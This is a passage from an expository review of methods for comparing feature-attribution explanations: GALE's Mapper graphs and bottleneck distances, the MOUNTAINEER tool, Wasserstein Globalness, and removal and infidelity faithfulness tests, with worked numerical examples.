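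The algorithm adds the nodes in order of value, and adds each link as soon as both of its nodes are present. As it does so, components appear and merge, and loops close. A feature's *birth* is the value at which it appears, and its *death* is the value at which it vanishes. If the algorithm only added nodes, a closed loop would never vanish, so GALE uses *extended persistence*, which follows the upward sweep with a downward one and gives every feature both a birth and a death. In *Statistical analysis and parameter selection for Mapper*, Carrière, Michel and Oudot (2017) picture the graph drawn with each node's value as its height. Each component is then a trunk that may have branches and holes, and the algorithm lists the vertical span of every trunk, branch and hole.

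The *persistence diagram* plots each feature as a point, with its birth and death as coordinates. The gap between the two is the feature's persistence. Features that cover a wide range of probabilities lie far from the diagonal, where birth equals death, and small irregularities lie close to it. The example has one component, at $(0.3, 0.7)$, and one loop, at $(0.7, 0.3)$. The loop closes at 0.7 during the upward sweep, and the downward sweep reaches its other end at 0.3.

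The distance between two diagrams $D_A$ and $D_B$ is the *bottleneck distance*:

$$d_b(D_A, D_B) = \inf_{\gamma}\ \sup_{x \in D_A}\ \lVert x - \gamma(x) \rVert_\infty$$

Here $\gamma$ pairs the points of one diagram with the points of the other, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_\infty$ measures the gap within a pair as the larger of the horizontal and vertical differences. A point with no close match can be paired with the diagonal instead, which counts as a gap of half its persistence. The distance is the smallest value that the largest gap can take over all pairings.

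Suppose one diagram is $\{(0.1, 0.9)\}$ and the other is $\{(0.2, 0.8)\}$. If we pair the two points with each other, they differ by 0.1 in both coordinates, so the largest mismatch is 0.1. If we pair each point with the diagonal, the mismatches are 0.4 and 0.3, so the largest is 0.4. The bottleneck distance is the smaller of these two results, 0.1. Adding a short-lived feature at $(0.5, 0.6)$ to the second diagram wouldn't change it, because that point can pair with the diagonal with a mismatch of 0.05. Since only the largest mismatch counts, two graphs that differ in one place can be as far apart as two that differ in ten.

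If a second method gives all eight applicants the same attribution, as the plain gradient does for any linear score, each interval contains a single cluster, and the graph is a line of three nodes with values 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. Both diagrams contain the same component, but only the first has a loop, which has to pair with the diagonal. A feature's distance to the diagonal is half its persistence, which is 0.2 for this loop, so the distance between the two methods is 0.2. Probabilities run from 0 to 1, so no feature's persistence can exceed 1 and the distance between two methods can never exceed 0.5.

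The diagram lists the graph's trunks, branches and holes but not how they fit together, which is why Carrière and colleagues call it a "bag-of-features" descriptor. Two different graphs can therefore have the same diagram.

### Choosing Mapper's parameters

Mapper's graph depends on the number of intervals (the *resolution*), the fraction of overlap between neighbouring intervals (the *gain*) and the distance at which the clustering stops joining points. With too many intervals or too little overlap, the graph can break into disconnected nodes. Carrière and colleagues note that Mapper is not robust to outliers, and show that on one dataset loops appear and disappear as the parameters change.

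Alvarado, Belton and colleagues (2024) prove in *Any Graph is a Mapper Graph* that an analyst can produce any graph from any dataset with enough points by choosing a suitable lens and intervals. The proof requires a free choice of lens, so it doesn't apply directly to GALE, which fixes the lens to the predicted probability. But an analyst using GALE must still set three parameters.

Xenopoulos and colleagues set them by *bootstrapping*, which means repeating a calculation on random resamples of the data. For each combination of parameters, they draw 100 resamples of the attributions with replacement, build a new diagram $D^*$ from each, and measure its distance from the original diagram $D$. They then find the value $\hat b_\alpha$ for which

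$$P\big(d_b(D, D^*) \ge \hat b_\alpha\big) = \alpha, \qquad \alpha = 0.05$$

A low value means that about 95% of resamples give nearly the same diagram. A similar limit is calculated for the number of connected components, and a greedy search is used to look for parameters that keep both numbers low.

These criteria favour simple graphs. A single interval with a single cluster would give a graph with one node, which is connected and hardly changes under resampling but contains almost no information. Simple graphs from different methods are also more likely to match, so the tuning probably lowers some of the distances between methods.

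### What GALE found

Xenopoulos and colleagues first tested whether GALE could pick out a badly chosen baseline. They created 20 synthetic datasets with five features, in which an observation belonged to class 1 if any feature was zero. They applied three methods, Integrated Gradients, SHAP and DeepLIFT, each with five baselines: zero, a distant point, Gaussian noise, uniform noise and a baseline found by training. DeepLIFT compares a neural network's internal activations with those for a baseline input. The researchers measured the distance between each pair of the 15 resulting explanation sets and averaged these distances over the 20 datasets.

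The three methods with a zero baseline were far from all the others. Their graphs broke into more, smaller pieces, and their scores varied more. This is the same problem as the black ball on a white background. With a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients scores any zero-valued feature as zero, even when that value decides the class.

The longer version of the paper concludes that attributions far from the consensus should be treated with caution. In this experiment the outliers were the bad explanations, but the researchers had designed the data so that four of the five baselines would be suitable. Capital One's *Using GALE to compare sets of ML model explanations*, by one of GALE's developers, goes further and presents consensus as a way to build trust, which assumes that agreement is evidence of correctness.

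A second experiment measured how much LIME's random sampling affects the result. The researchers ran LIME 30 times on each of eight datasets and added up each run's distances from the others. With tuned Mapper parameters, the average sum was at most 0.38 on six datasets, but 1.22 on the corners dataset and 1.88 on circles. On the diabetes dataset, switching from fixed to tuned parameters reduced the average sum from 2.70 to 0.38 and the average number of graph components from 36.4 to 4.3. On two datasets, the fixed parameters gave slightly smaller sums but more components.

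The same procedure can help set LIME's parameters. The researchers trained a model on data with six features, only four of which affected the outcome, and used LIME to generate explanations with two to six features. The diagrams were identical from four features upwards, so an analyst who didn't know the right number could have found it by seeing where the diagrams stopped changing. However, the experiment used only one dataset, and its features were independent, so it isn't clear how well this works when features depend on each other.

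The broadest comparison covered LIME, SHAP and the *explainable boosting machine* (EBM), a model that predicts by adding up one curve per feature and some interactions, so the parts of this sum serve as explanations. For each of 14 datasets, the researchers trained a neural network, which they explained with LIME and SHAP, and a separate EBM.

| Dataset | Observations | Features | LIME to SHAP | LIME to EBM |
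|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spirals | 100 | 2 | 0.00 | 0.11 |
| Circles | 100 | 2 | 0.12 | 0.34 |
| Corners | 100 | 2 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Linearly separable | 100 | 2 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Toy | 300 | 6 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Toy, signs flipped | 300 | 6 | 0.00 | 0.08 |
| Toy, interactions | 300 | 6 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| Breast cancer | 569 | 30 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Diabetes | 768 | 8 | 0.00 | 0.45 |
| Sonar | 208 | 60 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
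| Banknote | 1,372 | 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Ionosphere | 351 | 34 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Bank marketing | 4,119 | 19 | 0.01 | 0.44 |
| German credit | 1,000 | 24 | 0.00 | 0.45 |

The distances from SHAP to EBM match those from LIME to EBM, except on circles, where the figure is 0.35.

The distance between LIME and SHAP is 0.00 on ten of the 14 datasets, which Xenopoulos and colleagues interpret as strong consensus. The largest distance, 0.12 on circles, is partly noise. LIME's distances to 29 other runs of itself on that dataset sum to 1.88, or about 0.065 per pair of runs, so the distance between LIME and SHAP is only about twice the distance between two LIME runs. The same is true of corners.

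The distances of 0.44 and 0.45 to EBM are close to the maximum of 0.5. At that distance, one graph must have a feature that covers about nine tenths of the probability range and has no counterpart in the other. But these figures don't isolate the effect of the explanation method, because EBM is a different model with different predictions. EBM also returns extra scores for interactions, and switching the interactions off had an ambiguous effect on agreement.

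### What a distance of zero leaves open

GALE uses the attributions only to measure how far apart observations are. Suppose we swap the income and savings scores in every attribution in one method's explanation set. The distance between any two applicants stays the same, so the clustering produces the same groups. The lens doesn't change either, because it comes from the model. The original and swapped sets therefore have the same graph and diagram, and the distance between them is zero.

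In the eight-applicant example, applicants 2, 4 and 6 would still share a node after the swap, but savings would be the main reason for their predictions. Two methods can attribute every applicant's prediction to different features and still be identical by GALE's measure. Reversing the sign of every score doesn't change the distance either. These results follow from the measure's definition, so better tuning or more data wouldn't change them.

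The choice of lens can hide further differences. If two methods have the same intervals and each produces a single cluster in every interval, their graphs are identical whatever the attributions are. This would happen with the lender's model $3x_1 + x_2$ if the lender converted its scores to probabilities and had enough applicants to leave no large gaps between them. The plain gradient, gradient times input and Shapley values would all produce the same line of nodes, so the distance between their graphs would be zero, although they disagree about whether a low income counts for or against an applicant. Some of the zeros in the table above may have the same cause.

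GALE can compare methods with different scales because it ignores what each coordinate stands for. A large distance is therefore more informative than a small one. If the model is the same and the distance clearly exceeds the variation between runs, the two methods group the observations differently, but a small distance doesn't mean they give the same reasons. Xenopoulos and colleagues write that GALE "sheds no light on what are the correct explanations", and present it as a tool for quantitative comparison. They tested it only on tabular data with two classes.

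### MOUNTAINEER: looking behind the distances

The visual tool MOUNTAINEER, by Solunke and colleagues, addresses part of this problem by connecting GALE's graphs to the data and the scores. It runs inside a Jupyter notebook, the environment in which many analysts already write their Python code, and has five linked views:

- a two-dimensional map of the original data, which the analyst can also filter with database queries
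- the Mapper graphs of two chosen methods, side by side
- a grid of the bottleneck distances between all the methods
- the data table, with the distribution of every feature
- the average score that each of the two methods gives each feature

When the analyst selects nodes in one graph, the other graph changes colour to show where the same observations are. The distribution view shows first the features on which the selected observations are most unusual. The attribution view shows how each method explains those observations.

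The attribution view puts two methods on one chart by rescaling each method's scores so that its largest absolute score is 5. Two methods with swapped features would have their bars in opposite places, so the analyst could notice a difference that the distance misses. But rescaling can also make scores match by coincidence. If applicants A and B were the lender's whole dataset, A's savings would score 1.67 under the gradient, gradient times input and Shapley values, although the three methods measure different things. The bars also show signed averages, so opposite effects within a selection can cancel out.

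Solunke and colleagues also changed how the Mapper parameters are chosen. Carrière and colleagues had shown that a gain between 1/3 and 1/2 works well in theory, so MOUNTAINEER fixes it at 0.4. To set the clustering threshold, the tool draws subsamples of the attributions and averages the Hausdorff distances between each subsample and the full set. The Hausdorff distance is the largest distance from any point in one set to the nearest point in the other. Only the resolution still needs a bootstrap search, and on the credit data below the new procedure was 18 to 100 times faster than GALE's.

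Carrière and colleagues also have a rule for the resolution, but it requires the lens to change smoothly across the cloud of points. Solunke and colleagues note that attributions may not meet this requirement. The lender's gradient does not, because every applicant has the same attribution while their predicted probabilities differ.

Solunke and colleagues applied seven methods to a neural network that predicts whether an applicant will repay a home equity loan. The dataset has 9,871 applications and 24 features. The distance grid showed two groups. LIME, Kernel SHAP, occlusion (which removes features and records the change in output), Integrated Gradients and gradient times input were close together, and their graphs were plain lines. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad were further away, and their graphs had loops. Han and colleagues, who had trained the network, had already predicted these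 two groups from the quantities that the methods compute.

The attribution view showed that the five methods with line-shaped graphs also agreed on the four most important features, including the share of past credit accounts without late payments, and on the direction of those features' effects. The small distances between these methods could not have shown this on their own. For the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, three of the top four features were different.

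The plain gradient's graph had a single loop, and the researchers selected each side of it in turn. Applicants on one side had recently had a credit inquiry, meaning a lender had checked their record, and the number of months since that inquiry was the most important feature for them. Applicants on the other side had their last inquiry longer ago, and this feature mattered little for them. The other features had similar distributions and importance on both sides. SmoothGrad's three loops followed the same pattern, although SmoothGrad gave the inquiry feature less weight relative to the others.

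The researchers suggest that gradient times input and similar methods miss this effect because the feature matters only when its value is low, and multiplying a steep slope by a small number gives a small score. This explanation works if low values are also close to zero on the scale the network receives. Either way, the researchers used the loop to find a specific group of applicants and a specific feature, which they would not have found from a single distance or an average over the whole dataset.

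The second study used MOUNTAINEER to compare models that predicted who had a job. The data came from a 2018 survey of 159,299 adults in New York State. Solunke and colleagues trained six models with accuracies between 71.9% and 77.0%. They explained five with LIME and used the coefficients of the sixth, a logistic regression, as its explanation.

The graphs of four of the models each had a branch containing the same people. They were young, unmarried and mostly male, with less schooling than average, and almost all were unemployed. The four models gave them low probabilities of having a job, while the logistic regression classified them all as employed. All the models gave age a negative average score across the whole population, but the four models gave it a positive average score in this branch.

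Another branch led the researchers to look at people with cognitive difficulties. The test data included 2,745 of them, of whom 14.5% had jobs. The six models wrongly classified 74% to about 95% of those with jobs as unemployed. The researchers say this would count as discrimination if anyone used such models to make decisions.

This study also shows that models separated by a relatively small distance can still have explanations that differ in important ways. The logistic regression and the neural network were the closest pair, but only the neural network had the branch of young unemployed people. Years of schooling was one of the neural network's most important features, but only the seventh most important for the logistic regression. Each model also supplies its own lens, so the distances reflect differences in predictions as well as differences in explanations. The support vector machine's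 graph looked unusual largely because the model gave many people a high probability, which put most of them in just two nodes.

Three explainability experts, two from industry and one from academia, watched a guided demonstration of the credit study. They found the tool intuitive, and the academic thought that getting the same insights without it would take significant time and manual experimentation. One industry expert, who works mainly with SHAP, saw limited use for comparing methods in everyday work. These interviews are weak evidence that the tool helps people choose a method, because the experts saw a finished analysis and did not have to make a decision with their own data.

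Solunke and colleagues note that MOUNTAINEER shows only two graphs at a time, can handle a few dozen explanation sets at most, and becomes laborious to use when there are many features. Choosing the parameters is still slow on large datasets. For the employment data, the resolution search took between 19 and 62 minutes per model. They also warn that the graphs may be uninformative when the data are sparse or very noisy.

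### Is the structure in the graph real?

A stable loop or branch is not necessarily meaningful. Bootstrapping tests whether a graph changes when the data are resampled, but Mapper may also produce stable structure from data without distinct groups. *A Null Model for Assessing Mapper-Based Subtype Claims* (Topaz, 2026) introduces a test for this, which generates artificial data from a single bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution with the same variances and correlations as the real data and runs the same Mapper procedure on it. If the groups in the real graph differ no more than the groups in the artificial graphs, the real graph is not evidence of distinct subtypes.

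Topaz applied the test to four published analyses, which covered breast cancer, votes in the US Congress, basketball players and brain tumours. Once Topaz excluded groups with a single member, none showed significantly more difference between groups than the artificial data. Only one of 13 analyses in ten published Mapper studies had compared its graph with any kind of artificial data.

But a negative result doesn't prove that the groups are unreal. The votes in Congress also failed the test, even though they came from two actual parties. The test measures differences between the average values of groups, so it provides little evidence about loops. Adapting it to GALE would take some work, because artificial attributions don't come with predicted probabilities to use as the lens. In the credit study, the evidence for the loop goes beyond its shape, since the applicants on its two sides clearly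 differed in one recorded feature. The case for a branch or loop without such a link to the data would be much weaker.

Yan, Sevastjanova and colleagues (2026) point out in *TopoAlign* that GALE and MOUNTAINEER either analyse Mapper graphs one at a time or rely on the user to match nodes by hand. Their tool instead links nodes in two graphs that share data points, arranges both graphs so that linked nodes are in similar positions, and automatically finds corresponding regions. They use it to compare the internal representations of neural networks, such as those of a language model at two stages of training.

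An analyst could apply the same technique to attributions to detect when two graphs have the same shape but different people in their branches, a difference that a persistence diagram does not record. The technique would not detect swapped features, because swapping two features' scores in every attribution leaves the members of every node unchanged. The analyst would still have to look at the scores themselves to find out whether two methods credit the same features.

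## Comparing how much explanations vary across the dataset

GALE measures how far apart two methods are, so it doesn't measure any property of a single method. *Axiomatic Explainer Globalness via Optimal Transport* (Hill, Bone and colleagues, 2025) instead defines *globalness*, a measure of how much one method's explanations vary from one observation to the next.

A method is fully global if it gives every observation the same explanation. The plain gradient is fully global on the lender's model $3x_1 + x_2$, because every applicant gets $(3, 1)$. SAGE is fully global on any model, because it produces only one set of scores. A method is fully local if its explanations spread evenly over the whole range of possible scores. Most methods lie in between, and changing their settings can make them more global or more local. For example, adding more noise in SmoothGrad averages gradients over a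 wider neighbourhood, which usually makes the explanations of different observations more alike.

### Six requirements

Hill and colleagues start from six properties that they think any measure of globalness should have:

- The score is never negative.
- Small changes in the explanation set cause only small changes in the score, so an analyst can estimate it from a sample.
- Merging two explanation sets gives a score no higher than the weighted average of their separate scores.
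- The score is zero if the explanations spread evenly, and only then.
- A single explanation shared by everyone gets the highest possible score.
- Changes that preserve every distance between explanations leave the score as it was, while at least some changes to those distances affect it.

The last requirement is useful for comparing methods with different baselines. On the lender's model, for example, gradient times input and Shapley values produce clouds of explanations that differ only in position, so they should have the same globalness. But like GALE, a measure that meets this requirement cannot detect swapped features.

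Shannon entropy, a standard measure of how spread out a distribution is, fails the last requirement because it depends only on how common each explanation is, not on how far apart the explanations are. If half the applicants have an income score of $-0.05$ and half have $+0.05$, the entropy is one bit, and it is still one bit if the scores are $-1$ and $+1$. The *f-divergences*, a family of measures that compare two distributions through the ratio of their probabilities at each point, are unaffected by distance for the same reason.

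To demonstrate the problem, Hill and colleagues generated one-dimensional explanations in two groups, centred on $-12$ and $3$. Taking absolute values moves the first group to $12$, which brings the groups closer. Their measure rose from 0.43 to 0.60, while entropy stayed at 2.09 and total variation, an f-divergence, stayed at 0.71. They also report that the Kullback-Leibler divergence, another f-divergence, fell from 29.4 to 10.0 when they reflected the explanations around zero. The reference distribution was symmetric, so reflection can't change the exact value, and the drop probably comes from the numerical estimate.

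### The distance to an even spread

*Wasserstein Globalness* measures how far an explanation set is from an even spread. The calculation has four steps:

1. Subtract the average attribution from every attribution, so that the cloud is centred on zero.
2. Take as a reference the uniform distribution $U$ over a ball. The radius of the ball is the length of the longest attribution that any of the methods under comparison produces.
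3. Find the cheapest way to move the centred cloud onto the reference distribution, as if shifting piles of sand until they cover the ball evenly.
4. Divide the cost by the cost for a single shared explanation.

The cost in the third step is the Wasserstein distance:

$$G_p(\mu) = \left(\inf_{\pi \in \Pi(\bar\mu,\, U)} \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\pi}\big[\lVert x - y \rVert^p\big]\right)^{1/p}$$

Here $\mu$ is the distribution of explanations, $\bar\mu$ is the same distribution after centring, and each $\pi$ is a plan for moving one distribution onto the other. The experiments use $p = 2$, which means taking the square root of the average squared distance.

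This example has a single feature and a reference distribution that is uniform on $[-1, 1]$. If everyone has the same explanation, centring moves it to 0. The average squared distance from 0 to a point in $[-1, 1]$ is $1/3$, so the distance to the reference distribution is $\sqrt{1/3} \approx 0.577$. The score is the distance divided by 0.577, so it is 1 in this case. If half the people have explanations at $-0.5$ and half at $+0.5$, the optimal transport plan spreads the left group over $[-1, 0]$ and the right group over $[0, 1]$. The average squared distance falls to $1/12$, which gives a distance of 0.289 and a score of 0.5.

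| Explanations after centring | Score |
|---|---|
| Everyone at 0 | 1 |
| Half at -0.05, half at +0.05 | 0.93 |
| Half at -0.5, half at +0.5 | 0.5 |
| Half at -1, half at +1 | 1 |
| A quarter each at -0.75, -0.25, 0.25 and 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Spread evenly over [-1, 1] | 0 |

In the fourth row, two groups with opposite explanations, as far apart as the range allows, get the same score as a single explanation shared by everyone. For two equal groups at $-a$ and $+a$, the score is $\sqrt{1 - 3a + 3a^2}$, which falls until $a$ reaches 0.5 and then rises. Wasserstein Globalness measures the distance from an even spread, and a set can be far from even because its explanations are too similar or because they cluster at the extremes. A high score therefore doesn't prove that a method gives people similar explanations.

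With two features, the score can exceed 1. The reference distribution is a disc, and the average squared distance from its centre to a point in it is $1/2$. If half the people are at $(-1, 0)$ and half at $(1, 0)$, the average squared distance is about 0.651, so the score is $\sqrt{0.651/0.5} \approx 1.14$. The same arrangement with ten features scores about 1.28.

This contradicts the theorem that Wasserstein Globalness has all six properties. The proof of the upper bound skips the centring step. It compares every explanation set with a single explanation at the edge of the ball, where the distance is greatest, but the definition first moves any single explanation to the centre. The same example violates the requirement about merging sets, because each half is fully global on its own and scores 1, while the two together score 1.14. The upper bound holds with one feature and $p = 2$. It also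 holds for methods that only mark each feature as relevant or not, because the definition doesn't centre their explanations.

Other measures of diversity can take distance into account without treating opposite extremes as similar. One is the Leinster-Cobbold number, which comes from ecology and which *Assessing the Geographic Diversity of AI's Platial Representations in Image Generation* (2026) applies to the places in AI-generated images. In one version, it is

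$$D = \frac{1}{\sum_{i,j} p_i\, p_j\, z_{ij}}$$

where $p_i$ is the share of explanation $i$ and $z_{ij}$ is the similarity of explanations $i$ and $j$, with 1 for identical ones. If similarity falls exponentially with distance, a single shared explanation gives 1, the pair at $\pm 0.5$ gives 1.46 and the pair at $\pm 1$ gives 1.76. Diversity keeps rising as the groups move apart. The formula has no even spread as its zero point, however, so it would not meet all six requirements either.

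### Scores that depend on scale and on the other methods

Centring removes a constant difference between two methods, but not a difference in scale. Suppose one method's scores are spread evenly over $[-1, 1]$, and another method returns the same scores divided by ten. With the same reference distribution, their globalness values are 0 and 0.9. Gradients and Shapley values have different units, so a difference in their globalness may only reflect the size of their scores.

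The radius causes a related problem because it depends on which methods are compared. If one method has explanations at $\pm 0.5$ and another at $\pm 1$, they score 0.5 and 1 when only those two are compared. Adding a third method whose largest score is 2 doubles the ball's radius, and the first two methods now score 0.66 and 0.5, so their order reverses even though their explanations haven't changed. Hill and colleagues tested larger radii on synthetic explanations and on SmoothGrad explanations of a small survey dataset. The scores rose on average but their order stayed the same, so reversals may be uncommon in practice.

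The framework can avoid both problems. An analyst can rank the features in each attribution, measure the distance between two rankings by the number of feature pairs they order differently, and use a uniform distribution over all rankings as the reference. The size of the scores then has no effect. This version is less informative when size matters, since an applicant whose income barely outweighs savings looks the same as one whose income accounts for almost everything.

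### More features need more explanations

In practice, an analyst compares a finite sample of explanations with a finite sample of random points from the ball. Hill and colleagues prove a bound on the resulting error that shrinks roughly as $N^{-1/d}$, where $N$ is the number of explanations and $d$ the number of features. With 20 features, increasing the data from ten thousand applicants to a million reduces this factor by only about a fifth, from 0.63 to 0.50.

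The reason is that points become sparse in high dimensions. Ten points can cover a line at a spacing of a tenth of its length, but the same spacing takes 100 points in a square and $10^{20}$ in a 20-dimensional cube. *Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures* (2017) shows that for $p = 1$ the distance between a sample and a truly $d$-dimensional distribution shrinks at exactly this rate, so better proofs can't remove the problem. The uniform reference distribution always fills every dimension, even though the attributions may vary in only a few directions.

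Part of the bound comes from *On the rate of convergence in Wasserstein distance of the empirical measure* (Fournier and Guillin, 2013). For $p = 2$, the paper's rates apply to the squared distance, so some terms should shrink more slowly than the theorem states. This doesn't change the overall rate of $N^{-1/d}$ for attributions of limited size.

For attributions, Hill and colleagues favour an approximation called the sliced Wasserstein distance. It projects both clouds onto many random lines, computes the distance along each line, and averages the results. Computing each distance only requires sorting the points. *Statistical and Topological Properties of Sliced Probability Divergences* (Nadjahi, Durmus and colleagues, 2020) proves that the number of samples needed does not depend on the number of dimensions. However, choosing the lines at random adds another error, which can limit accuracy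 when there are many features.

The sliced distance also differs from the original. In the two-feature example, the pair at opposite edges of the disc scores about 0.92 instead of 1.14. Scores above 1 may therefore never have appeared in the experiments, but two extreme and opposite explanations still look almost fully global. An analyst should avoid comparing a sliced score with one from another algorithm.

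### Preferring the more global method

When methods are equally faithful, meaning that they reflect the model's behaviour equally well, Hill and colleagues recommend the more global one. They compare this to how people generally prefer the simpler of two equally accurate models. A method with more varied explanations is a more complex description of the model, and each explanation from a more global method applies to more observations.

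The analogy is only partly convincing. A complex predictive model can fit the noise in its training data, so its accuracy on that data overstates how well it will do on new data. Choosing a simpler model reduces that risk. An attribution method whose explanations vary may just be following a complicated model closely, and there is no similar reason to distrust it. But variation can also come from noise, as with LIME's random samples, and then the rule correctly favours the steadier method.

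A small set of explanations is also easier to read, and *ExplainReduce* (2025) suggests that it can often replace the full set with little loss of accuracy. The procedure picks a few local explanations to represent the rest. On the selected datasets, as few as five matched or surpassed the fidelity of a full set of 500. This supports the idea that many explanations are redundant, but not that one is enough.

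Hill and colleagues applied several methods to tabular and image datasets to see whether equally faithful methods differ in globalness. One of their three faithfulness tests, Inclusion AUC, measures how well the model recovers its original predictions as features are revealed, starting with the highest-scoring. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, four methods scored between 98.1 and 98.2. They were Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad with a noise level of 1, DeepSHAP (a faster approximation of Shapley values for neural networks) and guided backpropagation (a gradient method that blocks negative signals passing back through the network). The standard errors were between 0.18 and 0.50, so the four methods were tied. SmoothGrad had the most global explanations of the four, so the rule would select it.

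This result shows that the rule can distinguish between methods, but not that it selects the better one. Nobody used the explanations for a task, so the experiment doesn't show whether the more global method was more helpful. The methods might also tie on Inclusion AUC because the test is too easy to separate them.

Another dataset contained 170 people's answers to a 54-question survey about their relationships, which the model used to predict divorce. More global methods such as SAGE generally did better on this dataset in the other two faithfulness tests. Less global methods, including SmoothGrad with a noise level of 1, did better on two collections of photographs, CIFAR10 and ImageNet. But the plain gradient and unsmoothed Integrated Gradients, which were the least global methods, did relatively poorly on the photographs. Faithfulness was highest at an intermediate level of globalness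 that depended on the dataset.

Globalness rose with the noise level for all three methods that the researchers smoothed. They had rescaled the data to a standard deviation of 1, so at their highest noise level, 10, the noise was ten times as large as the normal variation in a feature. The noisy copies then contain little of the original observation, so one would expect near-identical explanations. Smoothing can also make the scores smaller, which raises globalness by itself. But on the divorce data, the version of globalness based on rankings gave consistent results, so smaller scores probably don't fully explain the rise.

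The researchers also checked the measure by taking explanations for images of a single class and adding other classes one at a time. Globalness generally fell as the images became more varied, most clearly for methods that started low, while SAGE stayed at 1. The measure therefore responds to diversity in realistic sets of explanations, although it behaves oddly at the extremes.

### The Jagged Boundary data

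Hill and colleagues also built a dataset, Jagged Boundary, in which they knew the right explanation for every observation. It has two features and two clusters of equal size, each containing two classes. In one cluster only the first feature separates the classes, and in the other only the second does. They then made the boundary between the classes increasingly jagged by giving patches of neighbouring points the same label, and trained a new neural network at each level of jaggedness. They counted an explanation as correct if the feature with the largest absolute score was the one that mattered in that cluster.

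Integrated Gradients had the highest accuracy. The correct explanations had low globalness, and Integrated Gradients also came closest to matching it. SAGE had low accuracy because it ranks the same feature first for every observation, which can be right for only about half of them, however well it measures each feature's overall contribution.

This experiment doesn't strictly test the rule, because the rule applies only to equally faithful methods and these methods differed in accuracy. An analyst who knew the accuracies would choose Integrated Gradients without considering globalness. Hill and colleagues conclude instead that methods do better when their globalness is similar to that of the underlying data, which limits the rule. If describing the data accurately takes two explanations, a more global method is better only until it starts to merge them.

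The rule is safe only if the faithfulness test can detect that loss. If the test has large errors, a method that separates the two clusters might appear tied with one that partly blends them, and the rule would then select the worse method. On CIFAR10, the standard errors for Inclusion AUC were between 2 and 3.5 points, so fairly large differences in faithfulness could look like ties.

Matching the right level of globalness isn't a reliable alternative. Suppose a method always gives the top score to the wrong feature, choosing the second feature in the first cluster and the first feature in the second cluster. Its explanations vary as much as the correct ones, so they have exactly the same globalness, but its accuracy is zero. With real data, an analyst also wouldn't know the right level in advance.

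Another complication is that the experiment's correct explanations describe the data rather than the trained network. As the boundary becomes more jagged, the network may start to rely on both features in some places, and a method that reported this accurately would score lower. Hill and colleagues present the experiment as a test for people who use a model to learn about its data, and the results are most relevant to those people.

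Data like these may call for one explanation per group. *Regional Explanations* (Amoukou and Brunel, 2026) proposes R-LOCO, which divides the input space into regions where the features have similar importance. It applies a global attribution method within each region and gives every observation the scores of its region. On the Jagged Boundary data, two regions would ideally be enough. A globalness score doesn't show how many groups there are or which observations belong to them.

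## Testing each explanation and averaging the scores

Hill and colleagues' rule applies only after a faithfulness test has shown that several methods reflect the model equally well. Most comparisons of attribution methods rely on such tests alone. An analyst tests every explanation against the model's behaviour, averages each method's scores over the dataset, and ranks the methods by their averages.

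Automated tests are practical for a whole dataset because a program can query the model as often as necessary, whereas nobody can inspect ten thousand attributions for each of several methods. If an attribution ranks income first, for example, the program alters the income and records how much the prediction changes. The test requires no ground truth, and anyone who repeats it should get nearly the same number. Many of these tests also work without a common scale across methods, because they use only the order of the scores and measure the result in the model's output.

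### Removing features in order of their scores

A removal test deletes features from an input one after another and records the model's output after each step. For an image, deleting a pixel usually means setting it to black or to an average colour. If the test starts with the highest-scoring feature (*most relevant first*), the output should fall quickly when the model relies on the features the method scored highest. The test can also start with the lowest-scoring feature (*least relevant first*), and the output should then stay high for as long as possible.

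Suppose a model is 90% confident in its prediction for an input with three features. Two methods each rank the features by relevance, and we remove the features in each method's order, most relevant first.

| Features removed | Confidence, method A | Confidence, method B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Mean | 0.475 | 0.55 |

Lower is better here, so method A wins. Both methods end at 0.2 because the order of removal no longer matters once all three features are gone.

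To score a method on a whole dataset, the analyst averages over the observations. Duan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations*, use the average drop after removing $t$ features:

$$\Delta_t = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[p(y_i \mid x_i) - p\big(y_i \mid \tilde x_i^{(t)}\big)\Big]$$

Here $p(y_i \mid x_i)$ is the model's probability for the correct class of observation $i$, and $\tilde x_i^{(t)}$ is the same observation without the $t$ features. If the prediction in the example is correct, the drop after one step is 0.4 for method A and 0.2 for method B.

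Some tests use a fixed number of features. Sarpong and Commey describe *comprehensiveness*, the drop when the top features are removed, and *sufficiency*, the drop when only the top features remain. A good explanation has a large comprehensiveness drop and a small sufficiency drop. Other tests combine two removal orders, most relevant first and least relevant first. *What Helps---and What Hurts* (2026) divides each image into 196 patches and sets them to zero one at a time in each order. It then subtracts the area under the most-relevant-first curve from the area under the least-relevant-first curve. On ImageNet, the paper's own method scored 0.382 and the next best scored 0.369.

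### Infidelity, stability and complexity

Since a removal test uses only the order of the features, it can't detect that a method gives one feature twice the score it should have. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, proposed a measure that also checks the size of the scores:

$$\text{INFD}(\phi, f, x) = \mathbb{E}_{I}\Big[\big(I^{\top}\phi(f,x) - \big(f(x) - f(x - I)\big)\big)^2\Big]$$

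$I$ is a random change to the input. The first term, $I^{\top}\phi$, is the change in output that the attribution predicts, and $f(x) - f(x-I)$ is the actual change. *Infidelity* is the average squared difference between them, so zero is the best possible score. On the lender's model $3x_1 + x_2$, the plain gradient $(3, 1)$ predicts the effect of every change exactly, so its infidelity is zero.

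Gradient times input and Shapley values are amounts rather than slopes, so they need a variant of the formula. The test replaces some features with baseline values and compares the sum of the replaced features' scores with the change in output. For applicant A, at $(0.1, 2)$, suppose the test replaces either income or savings, with equal probability.

| Method | Infidelity, replacing with zero | Infidelity, replacing with the average |
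|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input, (0.3, 2) | 0 | 5 |
| Shapley values against the average, (-2.7, 1) | 5 | 0 |

Setting income to zero lowers the output by 0.3, and setting savings to zero lowers it by 2. These changes exactly match the scores from gradient times input. The Shapley values differ from them by 3 and 1, so their average squared error is 5. If the test instead replaces features with their averages, the result reverses.

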